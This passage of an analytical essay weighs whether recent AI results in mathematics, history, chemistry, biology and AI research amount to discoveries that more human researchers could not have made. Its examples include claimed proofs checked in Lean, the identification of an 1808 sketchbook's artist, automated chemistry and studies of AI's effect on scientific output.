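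For the Riemann hypothesis, specialists answered all four within a day. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that statement. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them have formal proofs that they cannot accept a wrong argument, as Mint reports in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

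Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showed in October that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its model may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who works through the written version is studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

The claims stood as follows at the end of November 2026.

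| Claim | Written argument | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | 166 pages | Lean accepts a proof, but not the written one; the Clay Institute says the problem has "apparently been settled" and is reviewing it |
| October release (OpenAI) | 722 manuscripts | Buzzard noted on 12 November that nobody had yet run the stricter Lean tests on many of the results |
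| Yang–Mills theory, first part (OpenAI) | 1,147 pages, unpublished | Five physicists convened by OpenAI accept the Lean version, but do not claim to understand the written one fully |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 79 pages | Nobody can check it fully until the authors release a file of numerical data |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | None released | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the code |

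Alpöge's code runs to 17 million lines. At a line a minute, one person would need about 140 working years to read it, and 300 people would need about six months. Checking the proof by hand would therefore have been tedious but possible. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that an unnamed team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, which one person could read in about eight months at the same pace.

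### Neglected problems and hard ones

Most of the Erdős solutions look like work that nobody had got round to. If the typical solution joins an obscure technique to a known result, a few dozen capable mathematicians with a good library and no other duties could probably have found many of them. Yang–Mills is a similar but harder problem, since people knew the route but gave up because it was so long.

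The unit distance conjecture, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis had been open for about 80, 90 and 167 years, and many of the best mathematicians in the field had tried them, so AI did more here than clear a backlog of neglected problems. According to Hairer, though, a small group of people would probably have solved Navier–Stokes before long. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence of a new kind of capacity, because hardly anyone thought a proof was near. Even so, the figure of 167 years is misleading. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which earlier generations did not have.

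Mathematicians have not yet judged how new the ideas are. James Maynard of Oxford thinks the proof could rank among the pinnacles of mathematics once people understand it properly, while Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objects that it does not answer the question "why?", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. If Claude's chain of √X transformations holds up as the central idea, "faster searching" is a poor description of it, because someone had to think of such a chain before anyone could search for its length. According to the available accounts, Alpöge was partly responsible for that idea.

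AI is also using up the open problems on which we could compare it with people. In a September post quoted by Willison (2026), Tao complained that people are now mining good open problems like a non-renewable resource. A mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can prompt a huge AI effort to solve it. Once AI has solved a problem, we can no longer see how far people would have got on it.

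Human mathematicians may have been able to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI, since one was already trying. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on a proof without AI for almost twelve years, and a colleague posted his 940-page draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate and had been reading the draft for months, called it credible and without major gaps. About eight hours after posting it, the colleague added that several readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft, and Masullo says it is not fit to submit. If he can repair it without borrowing from the Lean proof, one gifted person will have matched the most famous AI result in mathematics in a little over a decade. Otherwise, the hypothesis remains the best candidate in mathematics for a result that more mathematicians would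 not have found.

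## Does knowing every field at once help discovery?

AI solved many of the neglected Erdős problems by combining an obscure technique with a known result. Anyone who knew both could have done the same, but few people knew both, because most researchers read little outside their speciality. A general-purpose model has learned from text in nearly every field. If discoveries often depend on joining facts from distant fields, that breadth may be a research capacity that no human team has.

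A team can cover as many fields as it has members, but one member may know a fact that would solve another's problem. If the first doesn't know about the problem and the second doesn't know the fact exists, neither has a reason to ask. They could all talk to each other, but in a team of 1,000 specialists, an hour with each colleague would take each person about half a working year. If a discovery depends on facts from three fields, each specialist would need about half a million three-way meetings, which would take 250 working years at an hour each. A model that has learned all three facts doesn't need the meetings, though it still has to connect the facts.

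This would be a difference in practice, since people already have the facts and could in principle combine them.

### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones, whose task model came up earlier, explained in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) why people know a shrinking share of what there is to know. Every researcher starts out knowing nothing, while the stock of knowledge keeps growing. If knowledge in a field doubles every 20 years and the amount a student can master stays the same, after a century it takes 32 people to cover a field that one person could cover at the start.

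Students can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by specialising, which makes them depend more on colleagues. Jones found signs of both in US patents. Inventors' age at first patent rose over time, they switched fields less often and their teams grew. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that Nobel laureates and other noted innovators began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its start. The average scientific paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000, according to Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), though expensive equipment probably contributed to the increase too.

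Each new scientist has to learn existing knowledge from scratch, whereas a new copy of a model starts with everything the original learned.

Researchers also do worse when they change fields. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far each of about 26 million papers departed from its author's recent work, by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited before. Of the papers closest to the author's earlier work, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The penalty has grown over five decades, and working with collaborators does not remove it.

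An AI system that supplies knowledge of the new field could reduce only the part of this penalty caused by ignorance. A newcomer may also lack contacts, equipment and a reputation, and readers may overlook the work. Much of what an experienced experimenter knows isn't written down, so a model trained on every chemistry journal may still be unable to explain why a reaction keeps failing in a particular laboratory.

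Research teams already find some useful combinations of distant ideas. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) looked at which journals 17.9 million papers cited together. Papers that added a few unusual pairings to mostly conventional ones were about twice as likely as average to be highly cited, and teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add such pairings. The argument for AI therefore has to be that teams miss many other useful combinations.

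### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described a link between two sets of findings that everyone had missed. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks in which the blood vessels in their fingers and toes narrow, usually in the cold. Researchers had reported that these patients tend to have thick blood, platelets (the cells that form clots) that clump easily, and blood vessels that constrict too readily. Diet researchers had reported that fish oil thins blood, reduces clumping and relaxes blood vessels.

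Together, the two sets of papers implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. Swanson found no article that proposed this, and the two groups of researchers rarely cited each other. He called such a connection undiscovered public knowledge, because all the parts were already in print.

The treatment still needed a trial. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, 5 of the 11 who took fish oil no longer had an attack when exposed to cold, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit. The trial was small, but it supported Swanson's inference for one group of patients.

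A larger team of readers could have found the connection, since a single reader who wasn't a doctor did. In 1988 he found another, between migraine and magnesium, through eleven indirect links. But nobody knows beforehand which two literatures to read together. If medicine has 10,000 topics, they form about 50 million pairs. At a week per pair, reading them all would take a million working years, or a century for 10,000 full-time readers. By the standard used for AlphaFold's database, more people could make any one such discovery but could not, in practice, complete the whole search.

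Conventional computing can shorten the search. Swanson and Neil Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith that takes two sets of articles and lists the words and phrases their titles share. For fish oil and Raynaud's, the list would include "blood viscosity" along with many irrelevant terms. A person then has to read the articles behind each term. A language model can do some of that reading and judge whether the claims fit together. The fair comparison is between a model and a group of readers with Arrowsmith, and the model's advantage would then be smaller than it appears from the million working years.

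For a while, models seemed to make little use of their breadth. In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why systems that had memorised so much had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and infer a cure. In his essay *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), Gwern Branwen suggests that models don't make such connections because they think only when someone gives them a task. He proposes a program that keeps picking pairs of ideas from a model's memory and checking whether anything interesting follows.

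Such a program would face an enormous number of combinations, which Agrawal and colleagues' model limits by assumption. The 50 million medical pairs are manageable, though, because at 22 minutes per pair, 10,000 copies of a model would finish in about eleven weeks. If one pair in a thousand suggested a plausible treatment, doctors would have 50,000 treatments to test. Testing them all, even in trials as small as the one for fish oil, would require 1.6 million patients.

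### The 1808 sketchbook

By late 2026 Patel's complaint was out of date in history as well as mathematics. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) describes an anonymous sketchbook in Yale University's Beinecke Library. Its 34 pages of drawings and watercolours record a round trip in 1808 from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior. Only three of the pictures are dated, and thousands of people travelled that route. Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, had spent many hours since 2022 trying to identify the artist.

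In autumn 2026 Humphries gave images of the sketchbook to GPT-6.2 Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model. He also mentioned two candidates he had considered, neither of whom turned out to be the right person. After 22 minutes the model named the vicomte de Chabot, a French aristocrat who had become a British army officer. Antena 3's *Noul model OpenAi, GPT-6.2 Astra, a rezolvat un mister istoric* quotes Humphries as saying that he had never heard of Chabot and at first thought the answer too unlikely to be right.

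Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes the search. Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, noted in his diary on 6 June 1808 that Chabot had left for the interior. Two days later the unknown artist drew the Chaudière Falls, at what is now Ottawa. The model then found a diary of Chabot's journey mentioned in a footnote to Juliette Reboul's 2014 doctoral thesis. The thesis is about noble families who fled the French Revolution, so fur-trade historians would not normally read it. Cleveland State University had the diary on microfilm, and the model suggested that Humphries order a copy.

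Twitchy's *She MAD! Howard Prof Trashes Fellow Historian's Discovery* (2026) reproduces the posts in which Humphries describes his checks. The handwriting in the diary matched the captions in the sketchbook, and Chabot's route matched the dated drawings. On 18 June, after his canoe reached Fort St. Joseph, Chabot wrote "I took a sketch" and described the same view of the fort that appears in the sketchbook. This last match is the most convincing. Humphries compared the handwriting himself, and others on the expedition would have followed the same route, but few of them are likely to have drawn that view.

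Yale's catalogue still lists the artist as unknown, and nobody has published an independent check of the attribution, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra раскрыла автора рисунков 1808 года* (2026). The attribution still looks sound, and the diary is valuable whoever drew the pictures. It runs to about 162 pages, and with it Humphries found extracts from records of the North West Company, a fur-trading firm. Some of the original records may no longer exist.

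Ana Lucia Araujo, a historian at Howard University, wrote in posts that Twitchy also quotes that the find was a discovery only for someone who doesn't study the period or know French sources. Humphries replied that Chabot's family is well known in French history, but that as far as he knows nobody had linked the sketchbook to Chabot or cited his diary in work on the fur trade. Araujo's objection doesn't show that the find was trivial. If specialists in one field knew of the diary and those in another knew of the sketchbook, historians had the same kind of gap that Swanson found in medicine.

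More historians could have done the model's search for the author of the anonymous sketchbook. In unwire.hk's *教授稱 GPT-6.2 Astra 22 分鐘追查匿名素描本 作者或是法國子爵* (2026), Humphries says that people could do the same research, but that checking the hundreds of people named in the model's sources one by one would take years. If it took five years, 60 historians could finish in a month. A history department could not spare 60 people for one sketchbook, but a society could easily supply them. In his own post, Humphries says that a human would be unlikely to replicate what the model did, which is true mainly because nobody would pay for the work.

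Breadth also seems to have contributed less to this discovery than the footnote suggests. Frobisher was a fur trader, so Chabot's name was in a source from Humphries's own field, and a patient colleague could have found it without knowing anything about French exiles. Radar Digital reports that when Humphries repeated the test with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, that model named Chabot in about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. So reading many sources was enough to produce the name, but proving it required a thesis from another field. This assumes that the trail led the model to its answer. Humphries admits that the model's workings aren't entirely clear, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes*.

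He gave the model other open questions besides the sketchbook. Punto Informatico's *GPT 6.2 Astra risolve un mistero storico in 20 minuti* reports that it often answered these with cautious hypotheses, and he doesn't think such models are ready for high-level historical interpretation. One striking success among several attempts is good evidence that a model can make such a connection, but it doesn't show how often models do.

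Other people have reported similar finds. Breen (2026), in *Using Opus 5.5 to discover a new eyewitness record of the dodo*, describes using an Anthropic model to locate what appears to be an unnoticed Dutch report of dodo hunting from 1615. Breen, a historian, had already studied the seventeenth-century trade in exotic animals and began with a specific question from that work. He also mentions Carter Church, a security researcher who used GPT-6 Astra to break a Napoleonic cipher that had resisted earlier attempts. Church was working outside his profession, though ciphers are closer to computer security than most historical problems are.

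### Do AI users explore less?

Hao and colleagues, whose figures on papers and topics came up earlier, found that scientists who use AI cover less ground than those who don't (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Nature, January 2026). We might expect them to cover more if AI helped them combine distant fields. Hao's team used a language model to sort 41.3 million natural science papers by whether the title and abstract showed that the researchers had used AI.

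Scientists who used AI published more papers than other scientists, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers. Scientists who built on the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another's work. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

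The narrowing is small compared with the threefold difference in output. Samples of a fixed size also can't show the total range of topics the AI papers cover. Three times as many papers could easily cover more in total, even if each sample is slightly more concentrated. The scientists who adopted AI may also have preferred crowded subjects that already had a lot of data.

The study also mostly covers earlier tools, because general-purpose models became widely available only in late 2022, near the end of the study period. A program that learns to classify galaxies needs thousands of labelled galaxies, so it is useful only where somebody has collected them. Humphries's model didn't need a collection of solved sketchbooks. Hao and colleagues' explanation for the narrowing therefore applies less to general-purpose models, though this doesn't show that these models widen the range.

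Tang and Yang (2026) compared 37,802 AI-generated research ideas with papers by people and found that the AI ideas clustered more tightly. This is more direct evidence against the argument from breadth than Hao and colleagues' study, because the ideas came from the kind of system that is supposed to have that breadth. But the comparison isn't quite even, because a finished paper also reflects the data its researchers happened to have and the surprises they met along the way, which would make the papers more varied than the ideas they began with.

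An earlier experiment suggests the same. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language research, and found only about 200 distinct ones per topic. Yet specialists who rated the best AI ideas and ideas from other researchers, without knowing which were which, judged the AI ideas more novel. So a model can produce an idea that seems unusual to a specialist and then keep producing much the same idea. In a 2025 follow-up by Si and colleagues, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, and the ratings of the AI ideas fell by more than those of the human ideas.

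Each copy of a model knows much more than a single scientist, but a thousand copies all know the same things and tend to start from the same places, while a thousand scientists know different things. Replacing the scientists with the copies could therefore let each researcher combine more knowledge but leave the group trying a narrower range of approaches. As the draws example showed, a narrower spread does the most harm on the hardest problems.

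How much the model's ideas vary may depend on how people prompt it. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) asked GPT-4 to invent products for college students that would sell for under $50. With ordinary prompts, its ideas were less varied than those from groups of people. When they told it to work in steps, first listing short ideas and then making them bolder and more different, its ideas were almost as varied as the human groups'. Inventing a product for students is much easier than finding a research question, so the same instructions may not work as well in science.

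Giving each copy a different starting point should help more than asking all of them to be original. A laboratory could give each copy its own pair of literatures and have it search for treatments the way Swanson did. In the cases so far, people have provided the starting points. Humphries started from his sketchbook and Breen from his interest in exotic animals. Even Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses for biologists to test, starts from a goal written by a scientist.

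## How far does superhuman skill at one task speed up a whole field?

A computer can do in one minute some calculations that would take an economist a working lifetime (about five million minutes) by hand. But economics has not advanced five million times faster since economists got computers. Jones takes this as evidence that research has strong bottlenecks (in his formulas, that θ is low). People still have to do the other tasks, which limit how fast the field advances.

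The comparison overstates how much time computers saved. Before computers, economists did smaller studies rather than spend their lives on one calculation, so even an infinitely fast machine could save only the time they spent on arithmetic. Computers mainly changed which studies economists could attempt. In 2014 Raj Chetty and colleagues used the tax records of more than 40 million American children and their parents to compare children's chances of rising out of poverty in different places. At a minute per child, clerks would need about 330 working years to go through the records once. Nobody would have paid for that, so computers gave economists results they would not otherwise have had. A new capacity can therefore matter a great deal to a field even if it barely changes the field's average speed.

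New tools also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who points out that computers took over central calculations in particle physics but people still do a large share of the important tasks. In economics, computers made it possible to process US government records, and researchers who want to use them now have to get approval from the Census Bureau, gain access to a secure research centre, learn how the files are organised and clear the results for release.

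AI could have a larger effect than earlier computers if it takes over more of the steps in research. In biology, Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, it still doesn't do most of the slow ones. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, making them a hundred times faster saves less than 5% of the time, or about ten weeks in a four-year project.

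But investment can ease a bottleneck. Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its platform. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the laboratory, not the AI. He is right about where the company saved the time, but a firm has more reason to pay for a fast laboratory if AI gives it a steady supply of designs to test.

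Where a computer can also test the results, AI can take over nearly the whole cycle. Google's ERA writes thousands of versions of a program and scores each one. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ERA produced 14 models for forecasting Covid-19 hospital admissions that beat the US government's combined forecast, and 40 methods for analysing single cells that beat the best human-developed ones on a public leaderboard. These are better research tools, but biologists still have to collect the cells.

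### Predicted crystals

In materials science, AI has sped up one step much more than the next. A crystal is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming other compounds. Physicists estimate this energy with density functional theory, an approximate simulation of the electrons. GNoME, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts which crystals will be stable, passes the best candidates to this simulation and learns from the results. In 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues reported that it had found 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with known crystals. Of these, 381,000 still looked stable when the team also compared the new structures with one another.

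By the end of GNoME's training, more than 80% of the structures it picked passed the simulation, compared with about 1% in earlier searches. Finding 2.2 million structures at the old rate would have taken about 220 million simulations. Each simulation takes hours, according to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). At five hours each, 100,000 machines would need about 15 months to run them all. That would be expensive but feasible, so conventional computing could have produced a similar list.

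The list was also less useful than its length suggested. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many entries were minor variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements. The two chemists also objected to calling the entries "materials", because nobody had shown that they had a use.

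Someone then has to make the crystals. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, mixes powders, heats them and examines the products with X-rays. Its software chooses recipes based on published ones and revises those that fail. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* gives 36 out of 57. Even the lower figure is about two a day. At that rate, one such laboratory would take roughly 500 years to make all of GNoME's 381,000 crystals, and 500 laboratories would take about a year.

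Josh Leeman and colleagues checked the A-Lab's products in 2024 and concluded that none was a new material. The predictions had put each element in its own fixed position. In real crystals, two similar metals often share positions at random, and the result may be a compound that chemists already know. They thought this was likely for about two thirds of the claimed successes. They also found that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. If they are right, the A-Lab worked quickly but discovered no new materials, because its software could not reliably identify what the robots had made.

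### Robin and Co-Scientist

In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two research agents for biomedicine. One of them, Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. The disease breaks down a layer of cells that supports the retina and clears away its waste. Robin proposed getting these cells to absorb more waste, suggested drugs to test and analysed the data. It eventually chose ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. People did all the laboratory work, and FutureHouse said the project took two and a half months from the first idea to the finished paper.

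The researchers also changed the experiment. According to a reader's comment on Blekhman's essay, Robin had proposed using cells taken directly from the eye and real retinal waste, but the researchers used a standard cell line and beads because they were quicker to get. The result therefore shows that laboratory cells swallowed more beads, which is far from showing that a drug can save anyone's sight. The same reader suggests testing a few of Robin's lower-ranked drugs beside its top-ranked ones. If they worked equally well, the ranking would have added nothing, and a random selection of plausible drugs might have done as well as Robin's.

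Google's Co-Scientist runs several agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Stanford researchers used it to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, or scarring, and it suggested vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. They tested the drug on organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from cells. A scar-promoting protein changes how cells package their DNA, and Tech Times reports that vorinostat reduced this change by 91%. The figure doesn't measure scarring itself. Researchers had already been studying vorinostat's class of drugs as fibrosis treatments for years.

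Another Co-Scientist result can be compared with human work on the same question. According to SAPO 24's *Google cria co-cientista de IA que colabora com cientistas biomédicos*, Co-Scientist proposed a mechanism by which genes spread between bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had already confirmed it by experiment but had not published it. Co-Scientist took two days and the Imperial team about ten years, but the team's decade included the experiments. The researchers also gave Co-Scientist a well-posed question and one of their earlier papers, which contained part of the answer. Co-Scientist may have saved a later team years of following wrong ideas, but people had already found this mechanism without it.

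### A new reaction in 31 days

In October 2026 (the date given by IT之家), Google DeepMind and the Polish start-up Molecule.one let AI choose the research question too. They combined Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, a chemistry system that directs Molecule.one's robotic laboratory. Chemists asked for a valuable new reagent and a method that would work in a single container.

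| Date | Step | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 October | Choose a reaction and write a detailed plan | AI |
| 12 October | Lay out 384 experiments, in 30 minutes | AI, with changes by chemists |
| 14 October | Start the experiments | Robots |
| About 20 October | Finish analysing the data | AI |
| Late October | Find out why nearly all the experiments failed | Chemists |
| Late October | Run 96 revised experiments, of which 37 worked | AI and chemists planned, robots ran them |
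| By 1 November | Run seven single-container reactions, of which six worked | Robots |

The AI proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule and joining two common drug building blocks with a carbon-carbon bond. The first round failed because nearly all the experiments used two ingredients that reacted badly with each other. Neither the AI nor the chemists had foreseen this, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*. The AI also misread some of the papers it cited.

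If the AI had come up with its idea instantly, the project would have taken 28 days instead of 31. Foreseeing the clash between the two ingredients would probably have saved more time. Bisht and colleagues suggest that models miss such problems partly because journals seldom publish failed experiments. They cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, in which a program trained on unpublished failures chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. A robotic laboratory can record every failure, so it could eventually give AI knowledge that no chemist has read. The Molecule.one project does not show that this has happened yet.

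The project eventually produced 52 compounds, according to Inc. Russia, and 39 of them had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* identifies the catalogues as Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. But any catalogue leaves out nearly all possible drug-like molecules, so the lack of a match is little evidence that the 39 compounds are useful. The new method's cost is more promising, because its reagent is less than a tenth of the price of a specialised alternative, but nobody has yet shown that the reaction works on an industrial scale.

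More chemists could have done this work. The three rounds included 487 experiments, and if a chemist can run five a day by hand, a team of five would finish in about a month. The idea is harder to replace, but Molecule.one and Google call the precise removal of single atoms a "holy grail" of organic chemistry, so chemists already knew it was worth pursuing.

An earlier project took about three times as long. In June 2026 OpenAI and Molecule.one reported that GPT-5.4 and Maria had found an additive that increases the yield of a reaction used to make some drugs. Jastrzebski, a co-founder of Molecule.one, says in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that this took three months from the first idea to a finished paper. Two different projects are too few to establish a trend. Jastrzebski hopes that ten thousand rounds of AI-run experiments might produce a science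 alien to people. At six days a round, running them one after another would take about 160 years, so finishing sooner would require far faster experiments or many laboratories working in parallel.

Chemists may soon have to intervene less often. *Vibe synthesis* (2026) describes a system that carried out a ten-step synthesis of catharanthine, a complex natural molecule, and made several ring-shaped peptides. In these longer projects, active human input made up less than 7.5% of the recorded actions and outcomes, and simple confirmation less than 5.2%. But these percentages give every action the same weight. In the Molecule.one project, finding the two incompatible ingredients would have taken up only a few lines of such a record, but the project might have stopped without it.

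### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual group of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. A string of short DNA repeats sat beside two genes, one for a known kind of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA and one for a protein of unknown function. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic credits Claude with recognising the repeats and the extra protein as parts of one system.

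About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for enzymes of this type and picked 20 leads. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* says the same work would take an expert weeks or months. If all the agents ran throughout, they used about 20,000 agent-hours. An expert works about 500 hours in three months, so one expert hour would achieve as much as about 40 agent-hours. The agents finished sooner because there were so many of them, and a few dozen experts could have matched them in a few days.

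People wrote the initial instructions and carried out all the experiments. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company formed the research group in spring 2026, so setting up the laboratory, searching the database and running the first tests took about half a year at most. The group has not shown what the system does. Researchers noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, proved that bacteria use them against viruses in 2007 and built the gene-editing tool in 2012. Lack of interest probably caused some of that delay, but a faster search would have shortened only the first step, finding the repeats.

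Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes and their associated molecules for four years. They had found the repeats and the extra protein more than a year earlier but had not published their findings. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had also shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later versions of Claude. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot read them and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system.

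Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether Claude learned from the Copenhagen group in training. They would need to see Anthropic's training data or test a version of Claude that could not have learned from the group. Either way, if Mestre's account is accurate, people could have made the discovery, because one research group already had, though with some help from AI in its daily work. Comparing four years with 21 hours is misleading, because the Copenhagen group spent its four years studying how the enzymes work as well as finding them.

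### Has science as a whole sped up?

FutureHouse says that Kosmos, a newer system than Robin, can do six months of research in a day. As Blekhman notes, the figure comes from early users' estimates. Users can judge how long the reading and analysis would have taken them, but their estimates don't measure how much sooner a discovery arrives.

Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for changes in scientific papers using records of nearly all those posted over about 20 years on arXiv, a large online archive, along with the full text of around 70,000. The number of papers classified as AI research had more than quadrupled in recent years, but output in other fields had accelerated only slightly. More than 40% of the computer science papers in his sample mentioned large language models or something similar, so the most visible effect of these models on science so far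 may be more research about them.

Authors who had been posting papers since before 2020 appeared on more papers each year, mostly because teams had grown. If two researchers who each wrote one paper a year now write two together, each has twice as many papers but the total is the same. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per author in this group was roughly flat. Papers did not contain noticeably more theorems.

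In a test of whether mathematicians were using AI to catch mistakes, GPT-5.4 reviewed 4,800 published proofs. An AI reviewer can be wrong about a proof, but it should find fewer errors in recent papers if authors had been checking their work with similar tools. Instead, the error rate seemed to rise slightly in 2025. Some errors were simple algebra mistakes that a language model could probably have fixed, which suggests many authors were not using the tools they had.

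These results could be consistent with Hao and colleagues' finding that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as others. If AI had tripled the output of one scientist in twenty, the total would have risen by only 10%. Comparing papers from before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would also miss any acceleration that earlier AI had already caused. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) describes nearly exponential growth in the use of AI models across almost all scientific fields for more than a decade.

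Most of Brand's measures also stop at the end of 2025, before the reaction and the enzyme system. They leave out private companies and projects that have not yet produced a paper, and they give little indication of how important the research is. Brand found that AI made his study much easier, and he thinks the tools will help science more once researchers learn to use them and the costs fall.

A modest acceleration would be hard to see in a few years of paper counts but could still matter. Jones considers a case in which AI raises annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%. After 150 years, productivity would be almost 50 times today's level instead of about 15 times. This increase in growth is far below his tenfold threshold for transformative AI, and AI could produce it by doing only what more researchers could do.

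## Is automated AI research more than extra AI researchers?

AI research has fewer slow steps than biology or chemistry, because researchers can run most of its experiments on computers and score the results automatically. A better AI system can also help build the next one. Forecasters often model this by treating AI systems as extra researchers, whose number grows with the available computing power. The accuracy of this model depends on whether AI agents find the same improvements that people would.

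### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly and can reach the top. The share of apples left on the tree is

remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per unit of spending. People reduce both terms, but agents reduce only the λ term.

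Suppose agents can find at most 60% of the possible improvements but search five times as fast as people per unit of spending, with people's rate set to 1. After 0.2 units of spending, agents alone would have found 38% of the improvements, and people alone would have found 18%. People would catch up at about 0.9 units and then pull ahead. Agents alone would never find more than 60%, however much was spent on them, while people alone would reach 60% at about 0.92 units.

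In this example, the number of researchers an agent is worth falls as spending on agents grows. The first dollar spent on agents buys as much as three dollars spent on people, but later dollars buy almost nothing because the agents have already found the improvements they can find. The best plan is to spend about 0.36 units on agents, which finds half of the improvements, and everything after that on people. People alone would have needed 0.69 units to find that half, so the agents save about 0.33 units. This saving stays the same however long research continues. Agents therefore give research a one-time jump rather than a permanently faster pace, and the next jump comes when a new model can find improvements that the current agents can't.

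The model assumes that people can reach every apple. Cunningham and Shetty drop this assumption only for agents that have overtaken people altogether. Because the model gives each picker a single height, an agent can't reach anything that people can't until it can reach everything they can. Real abilities are probably less orderly. Suppose people can find 100 improvements, and agents can find only 60 of those but also 10 that people can't. Agents alone would find at most 70 and people alone at most 100, but together they could find all 110. The agents would be the weaker researchers overall, but the 10 improvements that only they can find would still be a difference in principle, which a comparison of totals alone would not reveal.

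### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is the best public record of people and agents working on the same AI research problem. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates that this took about 1,650 hours of work, less than a working year for one person. The estimate leaves out most of the work behind the published methods that contributors borrowed.

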